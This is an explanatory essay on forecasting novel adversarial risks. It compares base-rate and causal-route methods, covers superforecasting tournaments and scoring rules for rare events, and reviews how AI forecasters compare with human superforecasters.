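# Forecasting Unprecedented Attacks: Base Rates, Causal Routes, and When a Method's Assumptions Fail

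## What do the two methods do, and what does each assume?

Forecasting an unprecedented attack means estimating the probability of a deliberate harm of a kind that has not yet happened, such as a theft by a method no thief has used before. This kind of danger is called a novel adversarial risk. Governments, insurers and companies want at least rough estimates because they have to decide how much to spend on prevention before the first case occurs.

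Forecasters have two main ways to estimate the probability of an event. In reference-class forecasting, they choose a set of similar past cases (the reference class), work out how often the event occurred among them (the base rate), and then adjust for whatever is special about the case at hand. Insurers, for example, use a base rate to price fire insurance for houses. In mechanism-based enumeration, forecasters list the causal routes to the harm, each one a sequence of steps that all have to happen, and judge the probability of every step. An engineer might, for example, list the ways a reactor could lose its cooling.

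Most familiar risk figures are base rates. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States as 1 in 3.5 million, counted over 1970 to 2007, compared with 1 in 8 million for floods. They then ask about a war with North Korea, or a cyberattack that leaves the country defenceless. Nobody can calculate a base rate for these events because there is no set of such cases to count.

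### The outside view and the inside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the two habits of mind behind these methods. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman traces the distinction to a textbook he was helping to write for Israeli high schools in the 1970s. After about a year of work, he asked the team to write down privately how much longer a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how long comparable teams had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

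Everyone on the team, including Fox, had taken the inside view, projecting forward from the chapters already written and the pace so far. Fox's second answer took the outside view, which leaves out those details and bases the forecast on what happened in a class of similar cases. Fox had known about the other teams all along, but that knowledge had not affected his first estimate. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) describe this as a general tendency to treat the current problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

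Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's second answer "surely a fluke" and does not offer the story as proof. He argues that a base rate gives the forecaster a rough starting point. If you know only that a woman lives in New York, you should guess that her height is the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son plays centre for his school basketball team, you should raise that guess.

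There is firmer evidence that people need the nudge. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) describes a study in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers, which can't be true of an average student. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average expectation was 20% lower, though still too high.

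Bent Flyvbjerg studies large construction projects, and he turned the outside view into a procedure. Costs in his data overran the forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years. If poor data or crude models were to blame, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as the models got better, and they do neither. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and, where planners are competing for money and approval, deliberate understatement. His remedy has three steps:

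1. Choose a class of past projects, "broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable".
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution and place it there.

If engineers price a rail line at 1 billion, a planner using only the average overrun would start from about 1.45 billion before asking whether this line is riskier or safer than the others. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, suggests using at least 20 to 30 past projects.

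The planner does not have to predict what will go wrong, which is a real advantage over any list of causes. Divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies delayed Kahneman's textbook. Nobody could have listed them in advance, but similar troubles had delayed the other teams too, so the seven to ten years already included their effect. The Muskrat Falls report makes the same point about construction, where past outcomes include the damage from risks that no one had identified.

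According to *Inside/Outside View*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, people now use "outside view" for more than reference-class forecasting, but the narrow sense is the useful one here. Enumeration is also not quite the same as the inside view. Both work from the details of the case, but Kahneman's team imagined a single path to success, while someone enumerating tries to list every path to failure.

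### What a base rate takes for granted

Flyvbjerg's procedure rests on the premise, stated in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), that a new project will do no better and no worse than similar past ones. Any adjustment starts from that prediction. The general form of this premise, which we call the stable-structure assumption, is that whatever produced the past cases will produce future ones in the same way. The forecaster doesn't need to know what causes cost overruns, but those causes must stay the same.

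Statisticians call the exact version of this assumption exchangeability. A set of cases is exchangeable for a given forecaster if the order of the cases carries no information, meaning that the forecaster assigns the same probability to the sequence y₁, …, yₙ and to every reordering of it. Any past or future case could then stand in for any other.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption. Suppose one company has thefts in the first two years of a six-year record and none afterwards, while a rival has none for four years and then thefts in each of the last two. Both have a base rate of two in six, so a forecaster who treats the years as exchangeable must give both the same probability of theft in year seven. Most people would worry more about the rival, which means they are using the order of the years and no longer assuming exchangeability.

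Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability describes the forecaster's information and not the physical process. Their example is random draws from an urn with an unknown mix of two colours, where each draw is evidence about the mix but the order of the colours adds nothing. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no cases has the same probabilities as one in which a single unknown rate θ governs every case and the cases are independent once θ is fixed. The probability of a particular record with k events in n cases is then the average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over the forecaster's uncertainty about θ. This probability depends on the record only through k and n, so a forecaster who accepts exchangeability can discard the rest of the history and keep a base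 rate.

Nobody believes that the future is strictly exchangeable with the past. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) treats data ordered in time as an obvious case where exchangeability fails, and a yearly record of thefts is ordered in time. Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, agree that tomorrow is not exchangeable with today, and suggest that people usually mean something weaker. Forecasters first describe what they can about the future from its known characteristics, then treat the remaining uncertainty as exchangeable with the uncertainty in the past. For example, if a company has doubled in size, they adjust for the doubling and assume that the remaining uncertainty is the same kind as before. This assumption is much more reasonable, and data can count against it, but it requires forecasters to have noticed the changes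 that matter.

### One firm, three base rates

A hypothetical payment firm has moved money for shops for 20 years and has never lost a large sum to theft. Five years ago, new tools made such a theft possible for a new kind of attacker. The managers want to know the probability that an attacker of this kind will steal a large sum in the coming year.

The raw frequency is zero in 20, and a forecast of zero is plainly wrong, because it would mean that the theft cannot happen. The usual repair is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. If an event has occurred k times in n cases, the probability that it occurs in the next case is

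(k + 1)/(n + 2).

To derive the estimate, the forecaster starts by treating every rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, before looking at the record. The forecaster then weights each rate by how well it fits the record, which is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The weighted average of the rates is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a theft and one without, and taking the fraction of years with a theft.

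With no thefts in 20 years, the rule gives the firm a probability of 1/22, or about 4.5% a year. If only the 5 years since the new tools appeared are relevant, it gives 1/7, or about 14%. If one firm is too small a sample, we could use similar firms. Suppose that together they have had four large thefts in 1,000 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm observed for one year), all by attackers of the familiar kinds. The rule then gives 5/1,002, or about 0.5%.

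| Reference class | Thefts | Cases | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, all 20 years | 0 | 20 | 1/22, about 4.5% |
| The firm, 5 years since the new tools | 0 | 5 | 1/7, about 14% |
| Similar firms | 4 | 1,000 | 5/1,002, about 0.5% |

The highest of these is nearly thirty times the lowest, though each was calculated correctly. This is the reference class problem. A single future event belongs to many classes, and different classes give it different probabilities. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the problem in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) reprints. It also affects real statistics. Most of the terrorism deaths behind the figure of 1 in 3.5 million occurred on one day in September 2001, so a count that stopped in 2000 would have given a far smaller risk.

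The 5-year count gives a higher estimate than the 20-year count only because it holds less data. Any five years without a theft would have given the same 1/7, or 14%, so the figure is not a sign that the new tools have made theft more likely. Neither of the firm's own counts includes a real theft, so the numerator in each is just the imaginary theft that the rule adds. In the count of similar firms, the imaginary theft hardly matters, raising the estimate from the raw frequency of 0.4% to 0.5%.

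Laplace's rule has other weaknesses when the cases are periods of time. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, notes that the user has to choose a start date, which is why the firm got two answers from one history. The result also depends on the length of the time step. If the same five quiet years are counted as 60 quiet months, the chance of at least one theft in the next 12 months is 1 − 61/73, or 16.4%, compared with 14.3% from the yearly count. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, propose a corrected rule for events over time. The correction is useful, but the firm's estimate depends far more on which class it chooses than on which formula it uses.

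After 20 quiet years, the rule gives a chance of 21/(21 + m) that the next m years will also be quiet. That chance is one half when m is 21, and it approaches zero as m grows. So no finite quiet record justifies any confidence that an attack will never happen. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses this apparently counterintuitive consequence, which seems about right for a firm worried about attackers.

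How might anyone choose among the three numbers? One answer is to see which way of forecasting has a good record, and for that forecasters use two measures. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20%, about 20% happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over many questions. Lower is better. Mellers and colleagues work through a forecaster who gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of still being president of Syria at the end of 2016. If he stayed, the score was (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16; had he fallen, it would have been 0.36. (Some researchers add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score, so published figures need checking before anyone compares them.)

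Calibration does count against one of the firm's methods, which is to apply Laplace's rule to its own record alone. Suppose the 1,000 firm-years came from 50 firms, each watched for 20 years, and every firm used this method. Their forecasts would add up to more than two large thefts a year, but only four occurred in the 20 years. A firm that has had no large thefts and uses only its own history will therefore tend to overestimate the rate of ordinary theft by a factor of ten or more. Pooling the firms' records corrects this.

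*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* goes further and concludes that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because different prediction methods are calibrated on different sets of cases and the forecaster can choose one that should be calibrated on the set of interest. That works well for road costs, but it helps the payment firm much less, because the firm needs calibration on thefts by the new kind of attacker, and there are no outcomes to check any method against. Next year's outcome won't settle much either. If there is no theft, all three forecasts will have excellent Brier scores: about 0.00002 for the similar firms, 0.002 for the 20-year count and 0.02 for the 5-year count.

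The philosopher Alan Hájek, who wrote the best-known modern treatment of the problem in 2007, drew a different lesson. On his view, every probability is conditional on some description of the event, so theft has no unconditional probability that the right class could reveal. If he is right, "4.5%" is incomplete until the managers add "given only that this firm has had 20 quiet years". Practical advice differs on how many classes to use. The training that Mellers and colleagues describe taught forecasters to consider several before turning to the particulars of the event, whereas *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) instructs AI forecasting agents to anchor on "the relevant reference class", which implies there is only one. The training gives better advice for the payment firm, if only because a manager who looked at a single class would not see how much the answers differ.

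### What enumeration takes for granted

Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, points out in an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus that people often make predictions without thinking of a precedent. Someone who sees a car coming can judge whether it will hit them without asking how often cars hit people. They know where the car is and how it moves, and they use this to work out what will happen next.

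Enumeration does this systematically. For a route with steps A, B and C, the probability of the whole route is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The forecaster does the same for every other route and combines the results, counting only once any case in which two routes succeed together. The forecaster must also include a probability, called the residual, for routes that nobody thought of. The payment firm's managers could build an estimate this way without using any of the three base rates.

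This method makes two assumptions in place of exchangeability. The first is that the list of routes is nearly complete; otherwise the residual will dominate the estimate. The second is that the forecaster can judge the probability of each step given the steps before it, which is harder than judging each step alone. Suppose each of three steps seems to have a 10% chance when judged alone. Multiplying gives 0.1%. But an attacker who gets past the first step has probably shown some skill, and might have a 50% chance at each of the other two. The route's probability is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as high.

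De Neufville gives an example of each outcome from the history of nuclear weapons. Before the first test, in 1945, the designers worried that the fireball might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air. They had no base rate, since nothing on Earth had ever made the atmosphere that hot. They worked through the physics and correctly concluded that too much of the energy would radiate away for the reaction to sustain itself. They still allowed for a "distinct possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, which is a residual stated in words. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, also had a strong theory of the process, but they left out a reaction. They assumed that only one isotope of lithium, lithium-6, would add to the explosion. Lithium-7 did too, and the bomb went off with 2.5 times the expected force.

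### Rare, new, or changed

People use the word "unprecedented" for situations that call for quite different treatment.

A rare event is one with a low base rate. Large thefts at firms like the invented one are rare, at four in 1,000 firm-years, but they can be counted. The forecaster is short of data and can get more by including more firms or more years.

An event without precedent, such as the firm's theft by a new kind of attacker, has a count of zero in every class that anyone can assemble. But whether an event counts as new depends on how it is described and who is judging. Described as "a large theft", this one has four precedents. Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them but familiar elsewhere, such as a city's first metro. He grants that the right class is harder to choose when the technology itself is unfamiliar, and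 that the method may miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent. De Neufville would still compare a nuclear war with conventional ones. He expects it to differ in important ways but to escalate similarly, so the record of conventional wars is some guide, though less of one the weaker the likeness.

The causes of an event can change even when the event is common and familiar. Suppose the payment firm also sees small card frauds every day and has tens of thousands on file. If the fraudsters adopt a better tool in March, the rate from January is out of date, however many cases are on file. Such a change in the process that produces events is called a structural break. It is easy to confuse with a lack of precedent because new causes often bring new events, but either can occur without the other. A river can rise to a record height while the weather patterns and the valley remain the same,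 and then the smaller floods of the past are still a good guide to the big one.

Laplace saw that the causes matter as well as the count. Applying his rule to 5,000 years of sunrises, he put the odds of another at about 1.8 million to one, but added that they are far better for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Knowing the mechanism can also reduce confidence that a pattern will continue. A manager who knew that the new tools had defeated the firm's main safeguard would take little comfort from 20 quiet years, or from another thousand firm-years recorded before the tools existed.

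## On which questions do skilled forecasters do well?

The payment firm's managers could hire forecasters with a proven record. Most of the evidence that such people exist comes from four tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions about world affairs, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, whose members included Barbara Mellers and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won by a wide margin every year. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts of about 500 events.

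### The intelligence tournaments

Mellers and colleagues attribute much of the success to selection. At the end of each year the project picked the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters, and had them work together in teams. They stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, whereas people who had merely been lucky would have slipped back towards the average the following year. Good forecasters tended to do well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge and to look for evidence against their own views, but the best behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often they updated their forecasts.

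The project also ran experiments on its volunteers. Some took a short course in probability that covered reference classes and taught them to average available estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others worked in teams while a control group forecast alone. The teams were more accurate in all four years, even though independent errors tend to cancel out, which is a reasonable argument for working alone.

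Finally, the project averaged the forecasts on a log-odds scale, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It then raised the resulting odds to a power estimated from the data. Suppose everyone says 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. A power of 2 would turn this into 49 to 9, or about 84%. The reasoning is that people who each reached 70% from partly different evidence would be more confident if they pooled it.

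Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that, over four years and more than 400 questions, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of IARPA's official control group, the rival teams, and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock and Mellers are reporting their own project's results, though IARPA oversaw the scoring. The results are also for groups, and Good Judgment, the company that now sells superforecasters' predictions, says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

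How far the result applies to other problems depends on the questions the forecasters were asked. IARPA wanted questions that would resolve soon, so that it could score the forecasts and the forecasters could learn from the outcomes. Its question writers also looked for events that they judged beforehand to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening, such as the Assad regime falling in 2013. They avoided questions that were too hard, such as whether the stock market would rise tomorrow, which almost nobody can predict better than by guessing. They also avoided questions that were too easy, such as whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people tomorrow. Leaving out events that seem so unlikely also removes nearly every novel adversarial risk.

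Base rates are useful in this middle range. A forecaster estimating whether a president will lose office within six months can look up how often presidents in similar trouble have done so. The stable-structure assumption is fairly safe over such a short period.

Updating helps because news arrives before the question closes, and a lack of news is informative too. If a ruler has a 30% chance of falling within a year, spread evenly over the months, then after eleven quiet months the remaining chance is only about 3%. IARPA averaged the scores over days as well as questions, so anyone who left the forecast at 30% paid for it. (Some of the apparent benefit of updating may just be diligence, since people who update often probably also read more.)

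Feedback also helps, because someone with a hundred scored forecasts can check their calibration and adjust. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein required both regular patterns and quick feedback before they would trust an expert's intuition. The payment firm's managers get only one outcome a year, and it is nearly always that no theft occurred.

### Five, ten and twenty-five years ahead

Forecasts are less accurate the further ahead the events are, but accuracy falls more slowly for skilled forecasters. In 2015 Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

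*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, covers forecasts that looked much further ahead. Tetlock collected them in 1988 and 1997, and nobody could score all of them until 2022. Participants gave the probability that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders, including secessions. The researchers chose these topics to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success, because they change slowly and have known warning signs.

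| Topic | Changes within 25 years | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 of 42 (12%) | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 9 of 40 (23%) | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists were clearly more accurate than the other group on nuclear weapons. At 10 and 25 years they also beat a hypothetical forecaster who gave every country the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, both groups beat the base rate, but the small gap between them could easily be chance. Errors in the border forecasts also grew two and a half times as fast with how far ahead they looked as errors in the nuclear forecasts did. A plausible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and needs facilities that a specialist can learn about, whereas a border may move after a sudden war or the collapse of a government.

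This evidence is limited. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 took part in 1997. The five nuclear changes come from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea are each counted for both 1988 and 1997. The researchers also found that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

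Besides countries, the nuclear list had one entry for any terrorist group. None has become a nuclear power, so everyone who put the chance at zero got a perfect score on that question, whether or not zero was a good forecast.

Long-range forecasters also have to work out how risk accumulates over time. A 1% annual chance of nuclear war comes to 63.4% over a century, by the formula 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰. Some people add the yearly figures and get 100%, while others in effect average them and stay at 1%. The formula assumes that each year is independent and that the annual chance never changes, which are strong assumptions about a century of politics.

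### Fat tails and false alarms

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks skill in forecasting tournaments is useless for the risks that matter most. In 2022, he and his co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" because it uses sports-like contests to assess extreme events. They prefer extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations in a dataset.

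Their argument depends on deaths in war having fat tails. One war can kill more people than all the others on record, whereas one very tall person hardly changes the average height of a crowd, because height has thin tails. A short record probably won't include such a war. A forecaster could then be right about hundreds of small naval clashes and still miss the event that mattered most. A yes-or-no question hides the problem further, because "more than 1,000 deaths" covers both a border war and a world war.

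Anyone who accepts this will pay less attention to the probability of a disaster and more to exposure, meaning how much there is to lose. The payment firm, for example, might cap the amount that can leave its accounts in a day. A cap limits the damage from any method of theft, including one nobody has thought of, and the managers can set it without a forecast.

Tetlock and colleagues reply that the tournaments were designed to help analysts with questions about the near future, not to measure extreme risks, though better answers to those questions may give early warning of something worse. They also use signal detection theory to argue that the two programmes complement each other. A warning system has a hit rate, the share of real threats that set off the alarm, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that do so. Making the system more sensitive raises both rates. More skilled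 forecasters can achieve a higher hit rate at the same false-alarm rate, but policymakers must decide how many false alarms to accept.

The paper illustrates this with hypothetical curves loosely based on tournament results. To catch 50% of real threats, superforecasters have to accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. To catch 99%, superforecasters have to accept them in 90% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 96%. So skill makes a large difference to someone who can tolerate missing half the threats, but very little to someone who, like Taleb, wants to miss almost none.

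The accuracy these curves show is also less useful when threats are rare. Suppose 300 of 1,000 suspected threats are real. Superforecasters at the 50% setting would catch 150 of them and raise 112 false alarms, which is useful. If only one of the 1,000 is real, they have an even chance of catching it and still raise about 160 false alarms, or about 320 for every real threat caught. Ordinary forecasters would raise about 620 for every real threat caught. This calculation generously assumes that superforecasters are as good at spotting rare threats as common ones.

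Tetlock and colleagues, who study forecasting tournaments, do not claim that skilled forecasters do well on extreme risks. They concede that there are "sound statistical reasons" to expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero" as events become rarer. They say that nobody has tested superforecasters on extreme risks and that neither side of the debate knows how rare events must be before the benefit disappears. Later tests have made little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored a 2022 contest about threats to humanity using 38 near-term questions.

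Their best point against Taleb is that deciding when to take precautions also requires estimating probabilities. People can tell a story in which almost any technology ends in catastrophe, as they have about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb's group accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous and would limit strict precaution to fat-tailed systemic risks. But dismissing a story as frivolous means forecasting that it is very unlikely to happen.

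For a novel attack, Taleb seems right that a good tournament record is weak evidence of skill and that managers should ask what they could lose. But they still have to forecast. A firm that can afford to fix only three of thirty weaknesses has to choose which three, and it will use probabilities to do so even if nobody writes them down.

### What a score can show about a rare event

Suppose the true chance of a large theft at the payment firm next year is 1%. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.01%, a hundred times too low. If the theft would cost 100 million, the first forecast implies an expected loss of 1 million a year and the second only 10,000, so the managers need to know which forecaster to believe.

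The Brier score will hardly help them. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast, and (q − p)² is the penalty for error. That penalty depends on the absolute gap between the forecast q and the true probability p, which is small when both are near zero. Someone who says 60% when the truth is 50% receives a penalty about a hundred times as large as someone who says 0.01% when the truth is 1%. A forecaster could therefore win a tournament while being very bad at forecasting rare events.

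The logarithmic score is stricter. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a confident mistake results in a very large penalty.

| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| Expected logarithmic loss | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| Logarithmic loss if there is a theft | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Logarithmic loss if there is no theft | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

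The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters well in expectation, but nearly all of the difference comes from the 1% of cases with a theft. If there is no theft, the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of a hundred scores better under both rules. Even with fifty independent questions of this kind, there is about a 60% chance that no event occurs on any of them, and the worse forecaster would then be ahead on every one.

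The long-range study had a related problem, because its participants could answer only in steps of 10% and were told to round very small chances down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of their answers. Under logarithmic scoring, anyone who gave zero to an event that then happened would have received an infinite penalty, so Tetlock and colleagues changed every zero to 1%. This is sensible, but it treats "impossible" and "one in a hundred" as the same forecast.

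The intelligence tournaments can't settle whether anyone can tell 1% from 0.01% either. Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 10% made them less accurate, so the finer distinctions did carry information. But the questions were chosen from the middle of the scale, so we can infer little from this about very small probabilities. The method of combining forecasts could make things worse. Squaring the odds, which turned 70% into 84%, would turn a group forecast of 1% into 0.01%, and it would probably take many years of outcomes to find out whether that was a mistake.

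### Where AI forecasters stand

By late 2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary tournament questions. The only benchmark that compares them directly with superforecasters is ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani, Tetlock and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated set of about 1,000 questions. Some of the questions are about data series, such as interest rates and share prices. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many of these are about political and other one-off events.

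Superforecasters were still ahead of large language models in October 2025, but Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called the gap modest in *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's also ranked above the median superforecast on market questions, which no AI had done before.

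Good Judgment had objected to such comparisons between AI systems and superforecasters since the spring. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* and then in *Not So Fast*, the company pointed out that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, mostly without the teamwork and updating that had helped win the intelligence tournaments. The AI systems keep improving and answer different, newer questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment adds that many "market" questions are really data questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. It also suspects copying, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

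Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of these objections are sound. The Forecasting Research Institute had already acknowledged in its July announcement that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time and that the results fit parity between AI and human forecasters better than an AI lead. It defends the market questions as the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about novel events. It also promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

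*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, examines the copying question by comparing 527 entries with the market price that forecasters saw. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, and the superforecasters had seen the price too. Without the price, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. The leading entries have search tools and more elaborate designs, so they may depend on the price much less. Still, a good score on market questions could partly reflect access to a market price, and the payment firm has no such price for a theft by a new method.

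Live contests avoid both the problem of the old human baseline and the faults of backtesting, in which researchers ask an AI about events that have already happened and try to hide the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the answers leak out. If a researcher in 2025 backtests a system on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a system that knows the date can work out that the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been settled until she turned 100 in 2026.

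People and machines now perform very close to each other in live contests. The Hindustan Times reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate Metaculus series, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks AI forecasters are close to human performance, which he did not think a year earlier, though he works with one of the companies that make them.

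How well forecasters do on other kinds of question, including conditional forecasts, remains open. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens first, such as a market crash if a certain party wins an election. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts consulted for that piece still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters, and a better test was forthcoming. Performance on conditional forecasts matters for mechanism-based enumeration because every step after the first needs one.

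There is also little evidence on distant or very strange events. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked two commercial systems for the probability that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake. He also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He admits that this looks bad, since he was rejecting their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views. If there is no treaty, both systems will score well, but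 he still won't know whether he was right to ignore them.

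## What happens to forecasts when conditions change?

Most questions in the intelligence tournaments were about events a few months away, which left little time for the causes of those events to change. AI provides a harder test. Several groups wrote down forecasts before the technology improved much faster than most of them expected, and many of those forecasts can now be checked.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

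From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. It ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists, who explained their forecasts to one another and could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations. Some questions would resolve by 2024 and others not until 2100. The organisers hoped to learn whether people who did well on the early questions held a particular view of the distant ones.

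By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
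| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave the four results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. The experts' higher probabilities count in favour of their view of AI, but by less than four independent successes would, because all four results depended on better language models.

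Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

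Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. The no-change rule forecasts that a quantity will stay where it is, and the trend rule extends its recent path. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change rule but not over the trend rule.

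The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or about unlikely events that did not happen, which limits what the payment firm's managers can learn from the result.

The trend rule also works for rapid change if the change is steady. Suppose a test score has risen by ten points a year for five years. Another ten-point rise would not be a structural break, even if it took the score to a level that seemed absurd at the start. Some of the surprise about AI may therefore have come from forecasters doubting that a fast trend would last, rather than from a change in the trend.

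The institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on every long-term risk it examined, so results on the early questions did not help show which long-term forecasts to trust. Forecasts of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of about eight. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among domain experts.

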